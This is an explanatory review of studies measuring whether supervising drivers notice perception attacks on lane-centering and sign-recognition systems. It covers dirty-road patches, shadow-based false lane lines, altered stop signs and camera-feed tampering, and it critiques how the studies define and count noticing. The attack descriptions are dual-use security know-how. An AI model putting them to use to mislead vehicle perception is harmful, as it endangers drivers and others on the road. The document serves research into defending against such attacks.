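# Measuring whether drivers notice perception attacks on driver-assistance systems in recorded driving video

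## The supervising driver and the road feature that misleads the car

A perception attack on a driver-assistance system is a deliberate change to the road scene, or to the input from a car's sensors, that makes the car misread the road. These cars steer and control their own speed, largely by camera, while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and steps in when the car gets something wrong. Computer-security researchers have built such attacks and shown that some can steer a car out of its lane. How dangerous an attack is depends partly on whether the driver notices it. Researchers mostly test this away from the road, by showing people pictures or recorded drives and logging their answers or when they press a key.

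### What the driver has to do

The usual terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels of driving automation by how the person and the car divide the work. At Level 0, the person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At Level 1, the car handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, called partial automation, it handles both, but the person is still the driver. From Level 3 upward, the car performs the whole driving task while the system is on. A Level 3 car can hand the task back to a person, who must stay ready to take over when asked. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone ready to take over while it operates within the conditions set by its maker, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere a typically skilled person could.

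Under the formal definition of Level 2, the driver supervises the system and "completes the OEDR subtask". OEDR stands for object and event detection and response, which means seeing what is on the road and responding to it. According to a note to the definition, the driver must do this because a Level 2 car cannot recognize or respond to some events. The duty appears in SAE's public chart, printed in SAE Update (2022), as "You must constantly supervise these support features". The wording dates from April 2021. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the technically equivalent international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review.

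The Level 2 definition does not guarantee the driver a warning. A Level 3 car must issue a timely takeover request when it reaches its limits, but the supervising driver of a Level 2 car may have to discover an error unaided. An error without a warning is a silent failure. A successful perception attack will usually cause one, because the software accepts the misleading feature as a valid detection and has no fault to report.

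The levels also describe the role a person is meant to fill, regardless of what the person does. In an example about cruise control, SAE International says that someone who stops watching the road "still has the role of driver". The standard therefore defines whose job it is to catch the car's mistakes, but how often people catch them needs to be measured.

### How well drivers supervise, and how cars check

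Many people now supervise driver-assistance systems. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas running the company's supervised driving feature. The agency estimated that about 2.88 million cars had the feature.

Drivers supervise driver-assistance systems unevenly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed drivers for a month and found that they were much more likely to check a phone, eat or do something else with their eyes and hands when Volvo's partial automation was on than when they drove unassisted. Some kept doing so while still satisfying the car's attention reminders (*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024).

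Those reminders rely on fairly crude signals. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the ones in Ford's BlueCruise system. It covers two nighttime crashes in 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. BlueCruise has a mode that requires hands on the wheel and a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways. In the hands-on mode, a sensor measures the force the driver applies to the steering wheel, and the car shows a visual warning after 15 seconds without any. In both modes, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze and head position, and the car alerts the driver after they have looked away from the road continuously for more than 5 seconds.

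A brief glance at the road resets that 5-second timer, so a driver can spend most of a trip looking elsewhere without triggering an alert. The driver in the first crash, in San Antonio, had looked repeatedly at the car's central screen and only minimally at the road. The second crash, in Philadelphia, showed that the camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of it. That driver was also impaired by alcohol, so her crash is weaker evidence about supervision itself. The NTSB found no braking or steering before impact in either crash, by the driver or by the car. In both, the driver of the car just ahead had swerved around the same obstacle moments earlier.

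A more recent case concerns openpilot, open-source driving software that owners add to an existing car by fitting a device made by comma.ai. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the same regulator opened an investigation in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles. Two of the crashes killed three people in total. The investigation covers an estimated 30,000 devices. Investigators have so far confirmed that the system was on in "multiple crashes", without giving a number. The obstacles were ordinary vehicles, and nobody has suggested an attack. But security researchers have tested several of the attacks described below on openpilot, and the crashes are a reminder that it can also fail in traffic when nobody has tampered with the road.

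A gaze camera can show that a driver's eyes were on the road, but even a perfect one can't show whether the driver noticed the attack, because a driver may look straight at a misleading mark without realizing anything is wrong.

### From camera image to steering

Automated lane centering finds lane lines by camera and steers the car between them. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) breaks it into three steps.

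1. **Lane detection.** The software crops each frame from the front camera to the area where the road should be. A neural network then picks out points that belong to lane lines, and the software fits a curve through them. Since lane lines change little from one frame to the next, many networks carry information over from earlier frames to keep the result steady.
2. **Lateral control.** The software plots a path, typically midway between the left and right curves, and calculates the steering angle that would best follow it.
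3. **Actuation.** The car turns that angle into actual movements of the steering, with a cap on how fast the angle can change. In the system that Sato and colleagues tested, the cap was a quarter of a degree every hundredth of a second.

Because of the cap, one misread frame could shift the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters at 45 mph. The misreading has to persist over many frames before the car leaves its lane, so the driver would experience a drift that starts too small to feel and then grows.

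The second and third steps take the curves from the first as given. If the network has fitted a curve to something that only resembles a lane line, the rest of the system will steer accurately toward the middle of a lane that does not exist. Ford's system stays on only while it finds markings on both sides, which protects against missing lines but not obviously against false ones. Newer software separates the three steps less clearly. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes openpilot as using a network that predicts what the car needs for planning its path directly from the camera image, so it still depends on that image.

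### What a perception attack looks like from the seat

Some attacks look like ordinary road wear. Sato and colleagues devised one that resembles a repaired stretch of road with dirt and pale stains on it. The real lane lines stay visible and unchanged, so a person would still identify the lane correctly while the car did not. Other researchers have used dark stripes that could pass for skid marks. A team at the Chinese company Tencent got a Tesla to follow white marks on a road that had no lane lines.

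Light can also mislead the car. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026), a study of drivers and false lane lines, examines bright stripes of sunlight inside a shadow across the road. A driver would see a patch of sun and shade like those that buildings and trees produce all day, but the lane-detection networks in the study classified the stripes as lane markings.

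Attacks on signs and on other vehicles are more visible. A driver might see stickers on a road sign or an odd pattern on the back of the car in front. The shadow study rates the pattern on a leading car as poorly concealed because it is large and in plain view, though this is the study's own assessment of a rival method.

Other attacks leave the visible road unchanged. Chen and colleagues list two: stickers on the camera lens, and tampering with the live camera feed through the car's control software. In at least the second case, even a fully attentive driver would see nothing wrong with the road ahead.

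What a driver can notice depends heavily on whether the altered feature is visible on the road or exists only in the camera picture. If it is visible but looks innocent, the driver may see it and distrust it, possibly well before the car gets there, or may notice the car doing something strange. If the change exists only in the camera picture, the driver can detect it only from the car's behavior, such as a drift toward the lane line, a burst of acceleration, or braking that comes too late or for no reason.

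The driver's second chance comes later and can be very short. In Sato and colleagues' experiments on recorded drives, the car left its lane on average less than one second after the attack began to take effect. A driver who saw nothing odd beforehand would have about that long to feel the drift, understand it and correct it. The 5-second gaze alert would be too slow to help.

### Why security papers test people at all

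When a network mistakes a stain for a lane line, the error endangers people in a supervised car only if the driver fails to take over in time, meaning resume the steering, the braking or both. Testing the network alone therefore can't show that the attack is dangerous. Level 2 cars are built on the assumption that the driver will take over in time. An attack that every driver spotted from a distance would cause few crashes, though it would be a nuisance and perhaps a crime.

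Researchers have defended the extra assumption in two ways. Sato and colleagues relied first on the attack's speed, requiring the car to leave its lane in less than 2.5 seconds, a common figure for an average driver's reaction time. They concluded that even a fully attentive driver who responded as soon as the attack took effect would be too late.

The argument from speed is weakest in its assumption about when the driver's time to react begins. A driver who has already seen the patch and found it suspicious has longer to react, maybe by several seconds, and the speed of the drift is then no longer decisive. The argument therefore also depends on concealment, and Sato and colleagues ran a user study of how the patch looks from the driver's view. The shadow study starts from concealment. It states that a visible anomaly can trigger an immediate take-over, and it therefore tested its pattern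 on people, 83.6% of whom failed to detect it in simulated driving video.

Chen and colleagues say that earlier work on these attacks "largely overlook[s]" human intervention. That seems too harsh on Sato and colleagues, who included the driver's reaction time in their definition of a successful attack. To study that intervention, Chen and colleagues ran openpilot in a driving simulator, injected the kinds of error that attacks on lane centering and speed control produce, and added automatic emergency braking and a simulated driver. Errors that pushed the car sideways remained hard to handle, although highly alert drivers prevented notably more of the resulting accidents.

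These drivers were software that followed fixed rules. If the car came within half a meter of a lane line, or a lane-departure warning sounded, the driver steered back to the center after a set delay. For speed errors, the triggers included unexpected acceleration and following too closely. The simulated drivers never looked at the road surface and always responded to a trigger, so the simulation can estimate how much a timely response helps, but not how often a real person would make one. Measuring that requires showing the scene to people and recording what they do.

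### Four ways a trial can end

In such a test, a trial is one showing of one clip to one participant. Some clips contain the attack. The test also includes comparison clips, which show unaltered driving, because people respond to things other than the attack.

A driving trial has the same four possible outcomes as a parent in the shower listening for a baby in the next room. The baby either cries or doesn't, and the parent either goes to look or stays put.

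| Outcome | The parent in the shower | The participant watching a clip |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | The baby cries and the parent goes | The clip contains an attack and the participant responds in time |
| Miss | The baby cries and the parent stays | The clip contains an attack and the participant does not respond in time |
| False alarm | The baby is asleep and the parent goes anyway | The clip contains no attack and the participant responds |
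| Correct silence | The baby is asleep and the parent stays | The clip contains no attack and the participant does not respond |

"In time" means within the response window, the part of the clip when the researchers count a response as detecting the anomaly. If someone presses the key after the window closes, the researchers count the attack as missed.

Hits and misses cannot be judged on their own. A participant who presses the key on every clip will "detect" every attack, and one who never presses will miss them all but raise no false alarms. A high number of misses can come from people who could not see the attack or from people who saw something but were reluctant to press. Telling the two apart requires comparison clips without attacks and a count of how often participants pressed the key during them.

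## One study from start to finish: sixty drivers and false lane lines

For the human study in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, the researchers showed drivers simulated trips, some with bright false lane lines on the road, and logged when the drivers pressed a key.

### The participants

After a small pilot to check the equipment, the researchers recruited 60 licensed drivers. Of these, 88% were between 18 and 27, and 80% were men. The group was 72% Asian, 20% White and 8% Black or African American.

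The researchers also asked how much experience each person had with autonomous vehicles. Half had none, and another 23% had used one rarely. Only 7%, or about four people, had used one very often. Most participants therefore had little or no practice supervising an automated system. It is hard to know how this affected the results, because someone used to partial automation might know what its lane errors look like or might have learned to trust it too much. Four frequent users are too few to show which effect is stronger.

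### The clips

The researchers made the clips in CARLA, a driving simulator common in research on automated vehicles. They chose a long, straight road in one of the simulator's ready-made towns and removed brightly lit or very reflective objects, which could have interfered with the attack pattern. The attack clips showed a shadow on the right-hand side of the road, with two bright strips inside it running alongside the real lane lines.

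The study used an attack clip and a comparison clip for each of two kinds of weather, a clear day and a bright overcast day with the ground still wet from rain. The researchers adjusted the scene separately for each kind of weather to keep the strips visible and effective, so the two attack clips differ in more than the weather. The strips in the overcast clip may also be more distinct than they would be on a real overcast day, because cloud scatters sunlight and blurs shadows.

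The road had no other vehicles or pedestrians. The researchers wanted participants to concentrate on the road surface, and they suggested that later studies add traffic. The empty road probably made the strips easier to spot, because participants had no traffic or pedestrians to watch. It also gave them less to be suspicious of in the comparison clips, which would tend to reduce false alarms.

The car traveled at about 10 and 8 km/h in the two attack clips and about 12 and 9 km/h in the two comparison clips, roughly jogging pace. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers tested whether the strips could pull a simulated car out of its lane at 10 to 60 mph (16 to 97 km/h), all faster than any of the clips. Participants therefore had much longer to look at the strips than a driver would at ordinary road speeds, which should have helped them.

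The car was also slower, on average, in the attack clips than in the comparison clips, though ideally the two would have differed only in the strips. A viewer might press the key because a car moving very slowly along an empty road seems wrong, so any difference in responses could come partly from the speed.

### A car that probably stayed in its lane

The purpose of the attack is to steer a car out of its lane, but the participants probably never saw that happen.

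For the clips, the researchers used the simulator's built-in autonomous driving in its cautious mode. CARLA's *Scripts catalogue* lists "cautious" as one of three behavior settings for its driving agents, alongside "normal" and "aggressive". According to CARLA's guide to these agents, one component reads the road layout from the simulator and plans a route as a series of points, and a second steers the car from one point to the next. The agent doesn't look for lane lines in a camera image, so bright strips on the road cannot mislead it.

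The researchers do not name the exact driving function they used, but the simulator's other built-in option also plans each car's path as a list of points taken from a map, according to CARLA's *Traffic Manager*. With either one, the car would have driven past the strips as if they weren't there.

The lane departures in the paper come from separate experiments with openpilot. The researchers ran it in the same simulator, on a miniature road, and in a real car that hit cardboard barriers. Nothing in the paper suggests that participants saw any of this. The researchers could have shown them recordings of the simulated openpilot drives, in which the car went off course. Participants could then have noticed the car drifting toward the strips on the road, as well as the strips themselves.

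The drivers could notice only how the road looked, so the study is evidence about how well the strips blend into a scene. It can't show how many drivers would notice the car drifting once it began to do so.

### The session

The university's ethics board approved the study, which used a cover story (a false or incomplete account of its purpose). After collecting demographic information, the researchers told participants that they were testing different weather conditions in a video game.

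They then explained that participants would watch a prerecorded video of an autonomous vehicle. Participants should press the space bar once if they felt that something "was not right in the simulation", and again when the situation had resolved. A script recorded the video time of each press.

The script also calculated the time between the two presses, which the researchers describe as the duration of the participant's reaction. This measures how long the participant thought the problem lasted, whereas a reaction time usually means the time between something appearing and the person responding. Someone who took six seconds to notice the strips and pressed again one second later would get a value of one second. The researchers could still calculate the usual reaction time, because they had the time of the first press and knew when the strips were on the road. They compared these times to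 judge whether a participant had responded to the attack.

After the video, participants answered more questions. The researchers used the answers to identify people who had worked out the study's real purpose, and removed them from the results. They then told participants about the deception in a debriefing. Debriefing them earlier would have revealed the purpose to everyone, so the researchers could not have identified those who had already guessed it.

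### The results

The researchers published three rates, one for each attack clip and one for the clear comparison clip.

| Weather | Attack clips with no detection | Comparison clips with no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 86% |
| Overcast, wet road | 85% | Not reported |

The middle column shows missed-detection rates, the share of attack trials with no response within the response window. The figure on the right is a no-alert rate, the share of comparison trials with no response at all.

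In clear weather, participants responded to 20% of the attack clips and 14% of the comparison clips, which contained nothing to find. Some responses to the attack clips were therefore probably not prompted by the strips either. If about 60 people watched each clip, the difference is roughly four people, which could easily be chance.

The researchers concluded that awareness of the attack was low and that an attacker would have a high chance of success against cars at Levels 1 and 2. The results support the first conclusion, since most participants did not respond to the strips and the few extra responses in clear weather are weak evidence that anyone did. The study cannot establish the second conclusion, because success also depends on what the driver does when the car starts to leave its lane.

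### What the researchers left out

The most important missing number is the no-alert rate for the wet comparison clip. The researchers made the clip, so they presumably have the data. Without that rate, the 85% is hard to interpret, because the published figures don't establish whether the strips changed how often participants responded. If participants also stayed silent on 85% of the wet comparison clips, the strips had no effect on the response rate. If they stayed silent on 95%, the strips tripled the response rate, from 5% to 15%.

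The researchers also logged response times but did not publish them. These would have shown whether the people who responded did so before the car reached the strips or only as it drove past them. Timing matters because the attack can work quickly. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers estimated how much time a driver would have to respond once the car began to deviate. In one set of simulated drives in their left-turn scenario, the driver would have had 0.98 seconds at 35 mph and 0.42 seconds at 60 mph.

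The researchers also don't say how many people they excluded for guessing the study's purpose. The demographic percentages fit a group of 60 (the 5% aged 18 or 19 would be three people), so they seem to describe everyone recruited, and the results may come from a smaller group. Some of the excluded people may have guessed the purpose because they noticed the strips. If so, removing them made the attack look harder to notice than it was.

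Finally, the researchers don't report how many viewings each percentage is based on, so readers can't work out how precise the percentages are.

### Where the 83.6% might come from

The figure in the paper's abstract, 83.6%, is none of these three.

This number already appeared in the first version of the paper, released in September 2024 under another title. In both that version and the current one, from November 2026, the researchers describe the same task in nearly the same words, with 60 participants and the same rates of 80%, 85% and 86%. The first version's table of participants leaves out race, but the other demographic figures match. The human data therefore date from 2024 or before. The researchers revised other parts of the paper more heavily. For example, the earlier versions ended with a defense that they called successful, while in the current one they report that defenses of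 this general type give only limited protection.

The 83.6% is not the average of the two missed-detection rates, which is 82.5%. It could be a weighted average if about 72% of the attack trials were on the wet road, but the researchers mention no such imbalance. If everyone watched both attack clips, the figure can't be the share of people who missed both attacks, because only 80% missed the one in the clear clip.

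The figures are consistent if the 83.6% includes the comparison clips. Suppose 59 people each watched three clips, and 47 gave no response to the clear attack clip, 50 gave none to the wet attack clip and 51 gave none to the clear comparison clip. Those counts round to 80%, 85% and 86%, and they add up to 148 viewings without a response out of 177, which is 83.6%.

This is only a reconstruction, and other counts might work too. But a definition in the earlier versions would make such a mix-up easy. It says the missed-detection rate covers both attacks that participants failed to detect and normal conditions that they "misidentified" as an attack. Taken literally, that would make the 86% a false-alarm rate, and participants would have responded to most of the normal clips but only a fifth of the clear attack clips, which is very hard to believe. In the current version, the 86% is a no-alert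 rate, which makes far more sense.

If the reconstruction is right, the headline figure counts people who correctly stayed silent on an unaltered road as having missed an attack. Removing them would barely change the figure, since 97 silent viewings out of 118 is 82.2%. But a single missed-detection rate still couldn't show the bigger problem, which is that participants were almost as quiet when there was an attack as when there was none.

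## Deciding what counts as noticing

Participants in the shadow study pressed a key when something seemed wrong. They might have pressed it because they found the bright strips odd, expected the car to follow them, or suspected that somebody had put them there. The share of people who notice an attack can be high or close to zero, depending on which of these reactions researchers count as noticing.

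### Five meanings of noticing

Ana, a hypothetical driver, is supervising her car as it steers itself along a two-lane road toward a stained patch of asphalt that will make it drift left.

Ana may see the patch and think nothing of it, because she drives over repaired asphalt every day. She may judge it unusual, perhaps because the stains have oddly sharp edges, without connecting it to the car's steering. She can see the real lane lines clearly, and it may not occur to her that the car could lose them. If she has experienced a lane error before, she may expect the car to misread the patch but blame a careless road crew. She may even suspect that someone made the patch to mislead cars, and then either take over or keep her hands near the wheel and let the car steer to see whether it stays in its lane.

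She doesn't have to go through these in order. If she is checking a mirror as the car reaches the patch, she may feel the drift and steer back without seeing what caused it. That would count as a successful take-over in a driving test but as a miss in a survey about the patch.

Each meaning needs its own question or action.

| What the driver does | How to capture it |
|---|---|
| Sees the feature | Ask afterwards what was on the road, or track the driver's gaze (which shows where they looked, but not what they registered) |
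| Judges it unusual | Ask whether they would expect to see it on an ordinary drive |
| Expects the car to misread it | Pause before the car reaches it and ask what the car will do |
| Suspects intent | Ask what caused it, before anyone mentions an attack |
| Decides to take over | Provide a steering wheel and pedals, and record steering and braking |

The wording of a question can give participants the idea that researchers want to measure. For *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers showed 121 people pictures of road signs, some altered to mislead sign-recognition software, and asked, "Do you think this image is likely to appear in daily life?" They avoided asking whether a sign looked malicious because that could have biased the answers.

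Their question measures whether people find a sign unusual, not whether they saw the alteration. The researchers' alterations included elements such as pandas, which they thought made the signs look like everyday artwork. A driver would almost certainly see a panda on a road sign, but might still say that such a sign was likely to appear in daily life.

A study outside driving shows how much the definition of noticing can change the result. *FlyTrap* (2025) is about an umbrella that misleads cameras built to follow a moving target. The researchers showed 200 people a video of a crowd that included a person holding an umbrella. 116 people did not notice anyone with an umbrella, 65 noticed but paid little attention, and 19 paid special attention. Only three participants thought the misleading umbrella could have an illegal use. The researchers could therefore have reported that either 84 people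 or three noticed, depending on whether noticing meant seeing someone with an umbrella or suspecting an illegal use.

### How well people think a car can see

Whether drivers expect a car to make a mistake depends on what they believe about its vision. Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, tested this with one stop sign. They recruited 281 people through a university's research-participation system and analyzed the answers of the 205 who passed two attention checks. The average age was about 22.

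Participants saw an ordinary stop sign and an altered version with a colored pattern over it, which was still easy for a person to read. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each picture showed a stop sign, and that current AI technology would classify it as one. Average agreement that the picture showed a stop sign was 4.96 for the ordinary sign and 4.92 for the altered one. Average agreement that AI would classify it as a stop sign was 4.50 for the ordinary sign and 4.15 for the altered one.

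The researchers took the altering method from earlier work in which AI had recognized none of the altered signs. By that standard, the participants' rating of 4.15 out of 5 for the AI was far too optimistic. But they lowered their rating of the AI for the altered sign by more than they lowered their rating of themselves. At least some of them had seen the pattern and suspected it would cause a machine more trouble than a person, even though nobody had told them the sign was malicious.

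The follow-up, *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covered many more signs. It recruited 230 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. It excluded 64 of them, including 34 suspected of using automated tools to fill in the survey, which left 166.

The researchers started with two pictures each of 11 kinds of road sign and made three altered versions of every picture, for a total of 88 images including the originals. One version had faint noise that was almost invisible to a person, another had a clearly visible pattern, and the third had its pixels scrambled so that neither a person nor a machine should be able to read the sign. Participants rated every image twice, once for themselves and once for AI, this time on a scale from 1 to 7.

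| Image | Mean rating, self and AI combined |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.16 |
| Faint noise | 6.16 |
| Visible pattern | 6.15 |
| Scrambled | 2.54 |

The visible pattern made almost no difference to how optimistic people were about the AI, although the researchers had expected more optimism when the alteration was hard to see. Across all four kinds of image, participants rated themselves at 5.33 and the AI at 5.18, and the gap didn't vary significantly between the kinds. If the gap was the same for each kind, the average rating of the AI on the two maliciously altered versions was about 6.1 out of 7.

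Participants also thought that signs they considered more important for safety were easier to recognize, for both the AI and themselves. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may believe AI pays more attention to a stop sign than to a roundabout sign, but note that people may simply be more familiar with important signs.

Oddly, a visible pattern lowered expectations of the AI in 2022 but not in 2025. Boredom may be part of the reason. The later participants answered 176 nearly identical questions in sessions that averaged 55 minutes, and the researchers list fatigue as a limitation. Participants gave the scrambled signs low ratings, so they were paying some attention, but spotting a scrambled sign takes much less attention than considering how a colored pattern would affect a machine.

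The benchmark for "overestimation" is also uncertain. The 0% figure comes from the 2017 work that introduced the visible attack, and recognition software has changed a great deal since then. In the 2025 study, the researchers deliberately didn't say which AI they meant, so a participant who pictured a newer system, or a car that also had stop signs marked on a map, could reasonably have given a high rating. The studies show that people rarely expect a machine to fail on a sign they can read, but it is less clear how wrong they are about any particular car.

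Neither study measured whether people noticed the attack. A participant who agreed that a picture showed a stop sign had recognized the sign, but may or may not have seen the pattern on it. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2025 paper and suggest that future researchers ask participants whether they detected the alterations.

### A stop sign, a dirty road and two videos

In *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) came closer to measuring all five meanings. They surveyed 100 US car owners through Prolific, another site for recruiting participants online. About half had used some kind of driving assistance.

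Each participant first rated four pictures: a clean stop sign, an altered stop sign, a clean road, and the same road with the dirty patch that Sato and colleagues devised. They rated their agreement with four statements about each picture from 1 to 7. The first was that the picture showed a stop sign, or showed the lane lines clearly. The second was that the AI in current autonomous vehicles would recognize the sign or detect the lines. The other two were that a human driver, and the AI, would handle the situation safely.

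Participants gave the altered pictures clearly lower ratings than the clean ones, so they could tell the two apart. But they had an advantage over a real driver because they saw both versions of each scene. The two road pictures also differed in other ways, such as the size of an oncoming truck. Zhang and colleagues expect these differences to have had little effect because they had told participants to pay attention to the lanes.

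Participants thought the AI would be worse than a person at recognizing both the stop sign and the lane lines in the clean pictures. With the altered pictures, they clearly thought so only for the stop sign. They expected the AI to find the lane lines on the dirty road about as well as a person would, which is the mistake the patch exploits. They still expected the alterations to harm the AI's driving more than a person's, but worried less about the dirty road than about the stop sign.

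Participants' average ratings of the AI on the altered pictures were still above the midpoint of the scale. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that they were unaware of the attacks, especially on the dirty road. But the ratings only show that people were fairly optimistic about the AI. A person could find the patch very strange and still expect a good camera to cope with it.

Each participant then watched one of two simulated drives, about 11 seconds long. In the dirty-road video, which 43 people saw, the car reached the patch after about 5 seconds, veered left and hit an oncoming truck. In the stop-sign video, seen by the other 57, the car failed to recognize the altered sign and overshot it near an intersection, without hitting anything.

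After the video, participants described what they thought had happened and what information the car should have given. They also rated five statements, including that they would take over in this situation, that an accident had caused it, and that an intentional attack had caused it. Zhang and colleagues had not called the scenes attacks beforehand, so the open question about what had happened was a fairly unbiased measure of whether anyone suspected one.

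People in both groups wanted to take over, and those who had seen the dirty road wanted to more strongly. They were also much less satisfied with the car. Neither group believed that an attack was the cause.

The difference in outcome makes the two groups hard to compare. A person who has just watched a car hit a truck will naturally say that they would have taken over, whatever they had thought of the patch. Zhang and colleagues say that the collision may explain the differences in the ratings. The take-over rating is also a judgment in hindsight, so it cannot show how many people would have acted while there was still time.

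The written answers are more informative. Of the 43 people who saw the dirty-road video, 28 mentioned a malfunction or confusion in the AI, and 24 mentioned the condition of the road. Nineteen said specifically that the car had misread the lane lines. One wrote that "the AI thought the marks on the road were the lanes", which is roughly how the attack works. Several others thought the patch was ice, including one who suggested that it "could have been a patch of black ice" that made the car swerve.

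In the stop-sign group, 54 of the 57 answers described the car as having stopped at the sign, although 13, including some of those 54, mentioned that the AI had not stopped or that a person had stepped in. Only three people mentioned that something was wrong with the sign, one of them calling it "somewhat odd looking (possibly vandalized)". Yet everyone in the group had been given two strong hints. They had rated a picture of the altered sign a few minutes earlier, and just after the video the researchers had asked them which traffic sign it featured, as an attention check.

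Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sign may have been too small or too far away in the video. They also suggest that participants may not have recognized the overshoot as a violation because human drivers often do the same. In the second case, a driver could see the overshoot and still find no reason to step in.

Another complication is that the survey's description of the driver's role didn't match its design. Zhang and colleagues designed it around Level 3, where the car asks the driver to take over, but before the video they told participants that they needed to supervise the car, which is the driver's job at Level 2. Some participants may therefore have assumed that the car would warn them. Of the 43 people in the dirty-road group, 34 wanted some kind of alert, and 11 wanted the car to tell the driver to take over. The car would probably do neither, because the attack causes a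 silent failure.

### Does a driver need to suspect an attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants "did not seem to be aware of the attacks". That is right if awareness means suspecting that the event was deliberate, but people who didn't call it an attack may still have noticed something.

Responses to the two videos show why suspicion of an attack is a poor measure of noticing. More than half of the dirty-road group mentioned the road's condition, and nearly half worked out that the car had misread the lines. Hardly anyone in the stop-sign group mentioned the altered sign. Yet the dirty-road group rated an attack as slightly less likely than the stop-sign group did. Both groups gave low ratings, but for different reasons. Many people in the dirty-road group had seen the problem and found an innocent explanation, while most of the stop-sign group had apparently not seen a problem.

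Ana can often avoid a crash even if she thinks the patch has an innocent explanation. She doesn't need to know who stained the road to hold the wheel, just as she wouldn't need to know who dropped a ladder on the highway to steer around it. If she thinks the patch is ice, she may slow down and take control sooner than if she thinks it is dirt. Suspecting intent matters more afterwards, when it might lead her to report the patch so that someone removes it before the next car arrives.

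A driver may also fail to act because she has an innocent explanation for what she sees. If Ana believes that the patch is only dirt and that the car's camera detects the lane as well as she does, she has no reason to take over. The ratings from Garcia and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues suggest that many people would start from that belief. She would then see the patch and wait, and might change her mind only when the car began to drift.

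Drivers do sometimes wait in this way. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied 106 drivers on a test track as they supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. For 76 of the drivers, the car would not brake for the object by itself. Of these, 21 crashed while looking at the object, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits and reminded them to supervise.

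In interviews, many of those who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the object or had realized too late that it wouldn't. In one of the experiments, the car also drifted slowly into the next lane, an error much closer to a lane attack, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing about it.

These results probably overstate how often people would wait on a real road. The drivers all worked for Volvo and knew they were on a test track, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Most of the 76 also avoided the crash. But the study shows that a researcher can't count a driver as having dealt with a hazard just because they looked at it.

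Drivers may also act late without trusting the car too much. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a moving simulator and tracked their gaze as pedestrians and oncoming cars approached their path. Drivers looked at the hazards about as early with partial automation as when they drove themselves, and earlier in one of the six kinds of event, but they acted later. When a pedestrian stepped into the road from the left, manual drivers began to brake or steer an average of 0.58 seconds before the event became an actual hazard. With partial automation, they began 0.39 seconds after that point. The delays for the other two actual hazards were similar, at roughly 0.6 and 1 second.

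Lee and colleagues had told participants that the system could not respond to any hazard, so misplaced trust is not the obvious explanation for the delay. The drivers had their hands off the wheel, and the researchers had asked them to keep the automation on as much as possible, which may have made them reluctant to intervene. A delay of up to a second would matter a great deal in an attack as fast as the dirty-road attack.

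Suspicion can also slow people's responses. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) studied people operating an unmanned ground vehicle. When the operators received no alert, they grew more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. The researchers classed 21.9% of the responses in these scenarios as over-reliance on the system. A driver heading toward a misleading patch at highway speed probably doesn't have time to investigate, though an operator may.

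Explaining to drivers what the car is detecting might help them. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Gao and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, again at Level 3, and measured the drivers' understanding and how well they took over. Their preliminary results suggest the benefit depends on the type of attack.

The definition of noticing should therefore depend on what the researchers want to claim. To claim that an attack is well hidden, they need to count the people who found the feature unusual, including those who blamed ice or a bad repair. To claim that it is dangerous to a supervised car, they need to count the people who failed to take over in time, including those who saw the feature clearly but left the steering to the car.

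## Choosing the footage, the comparison clips and how rare the anomaly is

Once researchers have decided what counts as noticing an attack, they need footage that gives people a fair chance to notice one. Researchers can use a photograph to test whether drivers find a stain on the road odd, but not whether they would respond when the car began to drift. The footage also determines how long people can look, what else they have to watch and how often something is wrong, and any of these can change how many people miss an attack.

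### Stills, edited video, simulations and dashcams

Researchers have four main kinds of footage to choose from.

| Footage | Main advantage | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Still frames | Researchers can pick the exact moment before the attack takes effect | No motion, no time pressure and no sign of how the car is behaving |
| Real video with a computer-generated attack | The same drive can appear with and without the attack | The added object may look pasted in, and researchers have to simulate any drift |
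| Simulated video | Researchers control the road, weather, traffic, speed and the car's reaction | Less natural light and texture, and less variety than on real roads |
| Dashcam recordings | Real roads, real light and real events | Researchers control little beyond the choice of clips, and recordings of attacks are scarce |

Making new recordings of attacks is difficult too. Sato and colleagues had no private test track and could not legally or ethically put their patch on a public road, so they added it digitally to recorded drives.

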